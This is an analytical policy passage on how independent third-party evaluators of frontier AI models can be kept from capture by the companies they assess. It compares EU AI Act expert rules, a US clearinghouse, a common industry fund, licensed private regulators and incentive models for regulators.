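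Some customers have to negotiate for the right to test a product they have bought. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI start-up whose licence would have barred a law school from any "test or review" of its system. The school had the clause removed.

Evaluators may also depend on AI companies for their next job. METR's founder, Barnes, says METR has to compete with the companies for staff. Its researchers could therefore expect job offers from the firms they assess, regardless of who pays for the assessment.

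### Flexible terms or fixed ones

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, defends flexible arrangements in which developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It says a check of the company's own tests may be enough for a model far below a dangerous level of ability, while a model close to that level might also need outsiders to apply their own methods. The forum also wants assessors to receive only "the minimum information necessary", to protect trade secrets and the model itself.

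Companies have good reason to ask how an evaluator protects their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The company decides what information evaluators need. METR thought it lacked important information about o3 but could not require the company to provide it. A company with something to hide would gain the most from defining those needs narrowly. The forum itself says that reviews of a company's whole safety argument work best with enough time for thorough analysis.

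In an April 2026 submission, Risto Uuk, head of European policy at the Future of Life Institute, argued for firmer terms for experts whom the European Commission appoints under Article 92 of the AI Act. Many of his arguments also apply to evaluators that companies choose. The Commission's draft regulation of March 2026 would give its experts every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and would let the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that could track the tests. Uuk supports both provisions. He also asks for testing periods that match the model's complexity, and for access to each model with and without its safeguards.

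Uuk considers the draft's independence criteria too weak. They cover factors such as shared ownership, management and contracts over the previous 12 months, and the Commission only has to take them into account. Uuk would bar experts with any current tie to a developer of general-purpose models, including research funding, advisory posts and computing access. METR's free use of models might count as such a tie, so a strict rule could exclude an evaluator that has never taken a fee. Uuk also wants to ban experts from joining an AI company for 12 months afterwards, in case they go easy on a future employer.

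In one large concession, Uuk would allow experts to come straight from AI companies until August 2028, with no restriction on past ties, because so few other people are qualified. The forum also sees a shortage of qualified assessors and recommends a system for accrediting them and programmes to train more.

### EU rules for evaluators that companies hire

The AI Office is working separately on rules for evaluators whom developers engage under the code of practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively set for 15 July, on how independent and qualified these evaluators should be. The workshop excluded the rules for the Commission's scientific panel and for experts it appoints under Article 92. The Commission's own contractors are also a separate matter.

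By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have published any requirements from this work. A developer that wants to show it has followed the code therefore has little official guidance on whether its evaluator is independent enough.

The Commission said it would choose participants for their experience of high-quality evaluations or their prominent writing on the subject. These people know what a good test requires, but some run organisations that the rules will cover, so they could favour qualifications that they have and newcomers lack. Requirements that are too strict will leave a few established evaluators with little competition, but if they are too loose, developers can choose a lenient evaluator.

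### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms that meet minimum standards. AI companies could join voluntarily and would pay fees to support the system. The clearinghouse, not the company, would choose the auditor for each audit.

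A company in the scheme could no longer choose its own auditor, and an auditor would have less reason to fear losing a client to a more lenient competitor. The Gujarat audit reform also included neutral assignment, but the factories there had to be audited. Under the federation's plan, a company that expected harsh treatment could stay out, and a member could threaten to leave. Neutral assignment alone would not give auditors more time or information, so the clearinghouse would need separate rules on access.

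Auditors would depend on the clearinghouse for accreditation and work, which would give whoever controlled it power over them. The Federation of American Scientists itself expects partisan influence over federal agencies to grow, because recent Supreme Court decisions have limited their independence. A White House that disliked alarming reports could press the clearinghouse to drop the auditors who wrote them. Choosing at random among accredited firms would prevent favouritism in assigning audits, but not in accreditation. Large auditing firms could also lobby for standards that small rivals couldn't afford to meet.

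### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, so a company investing $100 billion would pay $50 million.

Evaluators would no longer depend on any one company's fee. This would matter more to Apollo than to METR, which charges no fee. Both would still need developers to give them access. To address this, Koivula and Tlaie want assessors to have a protected way to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Those penalties would need legal force, since a company that joined voluntarily could leave instead of paying.

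The fund would also leave in place the interests that all its contributors share. Each might want the fund to examine its competitors closely, but none would gain from a finding that the whole industry's safety methods don't work. Assessors who depended on the fund might learn to avoid asking whether those methods work.

To limit the companies' influence, Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. But they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the seed money, so the companies could shape the fund's rules from the start. Later, the largest contributor could threaten to withdraw. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but require legislation.

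They would also rotate assessors who work with a single company after a set period. Rotation makes it harder for an assessor and a company to become too close, but each new assessor has to learn the company's systems. Rotation alone is also a weak safeguard, since false reports were common in Gujarat even though it already rotated its auditors.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, goes further and proposes that private firms do the regulating. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch to another. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's targets, and the government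 could withdraw the licence of one that failed.

Because oversight would be compulsory, a regulator could demand access as a condition of its approval instead of relying on a company's goodwill. But the company would still choose and pay its regulator, so a lenient regulator could attract business until the government noticed.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al.) models how a government should reward such regulators. Companies in the model can act safely or recklessly, and can adjust to how thorough their regulator is. Regulators can invest in thorough methods or save the money. Over time, companies and regulators tend to copy whatever has worked for others.

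Even if regulators receive a bounty for each reckless company they catch, competition between them can make oversight worse. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $1 million more than a superficial one, and the bounty is $4 million. If half the companies were reckless whatever their regulator did, a thorough regulator would earn an average of $2 million per inspection in bounties and come out $1 million ahead. But companies learn to act safely when their regulator is thorough. Thorough regulators then catch nobody and lose $1 million per inspection. Other regulators stop copying them, superficial inspection spreads, and the companies become reckless again.

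Bova and co-authors recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator except those it catches missing unsafe behaviour they should have detected. If the payment is $4 million, a thorough regulator keeps $3 million after its extra costs. A superficial regulator with reckless clients keeps the full $4 million, but only if the government doesn't notice what it missed. Thoroughness is more profitable if the government catches more than 25% of such failures. Competition then favours thorough regulators, because regulators copy the more profitable method.

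The companies' freedom to choose their regulator makes the government's task harder. If leniency also brings a superficial regulator an extra $1 million of business, the government has to catch more than 50% of failures. It would need its own skilled testers to repeat a sample of the regulators' work, and the American testing centre could hardly afford them on its current budget.

AI companies could capture this system through their spending, because there are only a few large developers and losing one as a client could ruin a regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI companies could also influence the government's targets, since they know more about the technology than the officials who set them. Clark worked for OpenAI when he proposed the system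 and later co-founded Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from the industry it would regulate.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar division of work, with private auditors under public supervision. An "auditor of auditors", using standards approved by the government, could withdraw an auditing firm's accreditation. Standard contract terms would make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between an AI company and an auditor. Several of the paper's authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, which could gain business from the plan but would also have to accept closer supervision.
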